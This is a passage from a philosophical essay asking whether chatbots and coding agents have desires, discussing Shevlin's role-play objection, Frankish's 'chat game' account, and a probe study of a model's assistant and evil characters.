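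Shevlin objects that role-play normally requires someone playing the role. An actor who plays an angry man needn't be angry, but he does want to give a convincing performance. If a chatbot has no desires at all, it is unclear what corresponds to the actor. Perhaps nothing does, and its text is like the story produced by a Surrealist game in which each player adds a part after seeing only a fragment of what came before. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits base models, which tend to drift between voices. He thinks it fits recent assistants less well, because they keep a fairly stable character while they search the web, take in new information and work with other agents. He suggests that these assistants may be minimal agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, but perhaps little else.

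Frankish adopts a form of interpretationism because he wants to give models the benefit of the doubt. Even so, he describes chatbots as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", because he credits them with many beliefs but only one basic desire, to play what he calls the *chat game*. Players aim to give replies that are informative, true, relevant and clear, though a user can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction or verse. On this account, when ChatGPT answers that Balzac married in Berdychiv, it believes that he did and that saying so is a good move, but it doesn't want to inform anyone.

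Frankish denies that chatbots have other desires because they have no needs. People want to inform and persuade one another because they depend on cooperation to survive, whereas a chatbot gains nothing by informing us. But Frankish is willing to say that a chess computer wants to play chess, and it has no needs either. His better argument is that we shouldn't attribute more desires than we need to predict what a system does.

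By that standard, one desire may no longer be enough. The rules of the chat game don't explain why models prefer short lists of temperatures but are more willing to write long lists of metaphors. Frankish also says we credit people with richer desires because their words are connected with so much else they do. He was writing about chatbots that could only talk. A coding agent's words are connected with the files it edits and the tests it runs, so the same reasoning supports crediting it with at least a desire to complete its task.

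On a causal account, it also matters how a model produces its different characters. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the choices of the usual helpful assistant and found that the probe could also predict and steer the choices of other characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. We would expect this result if the model were an actor with a single method for working out what its current character would choose, but also if the same internal state served as the desire of whichever character was active, with no actor behind the characters.

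The two explanations differ over what lies behind the characters. A human actor has some desires whatever part she plays, so she will leave the stage if the theatre catches fire. Researchers could look for preferences that a model keeps in every role, including roles that give it a reason to abandon them. The evil character's choices suggest that preferences between ordinary tasks change with the role.
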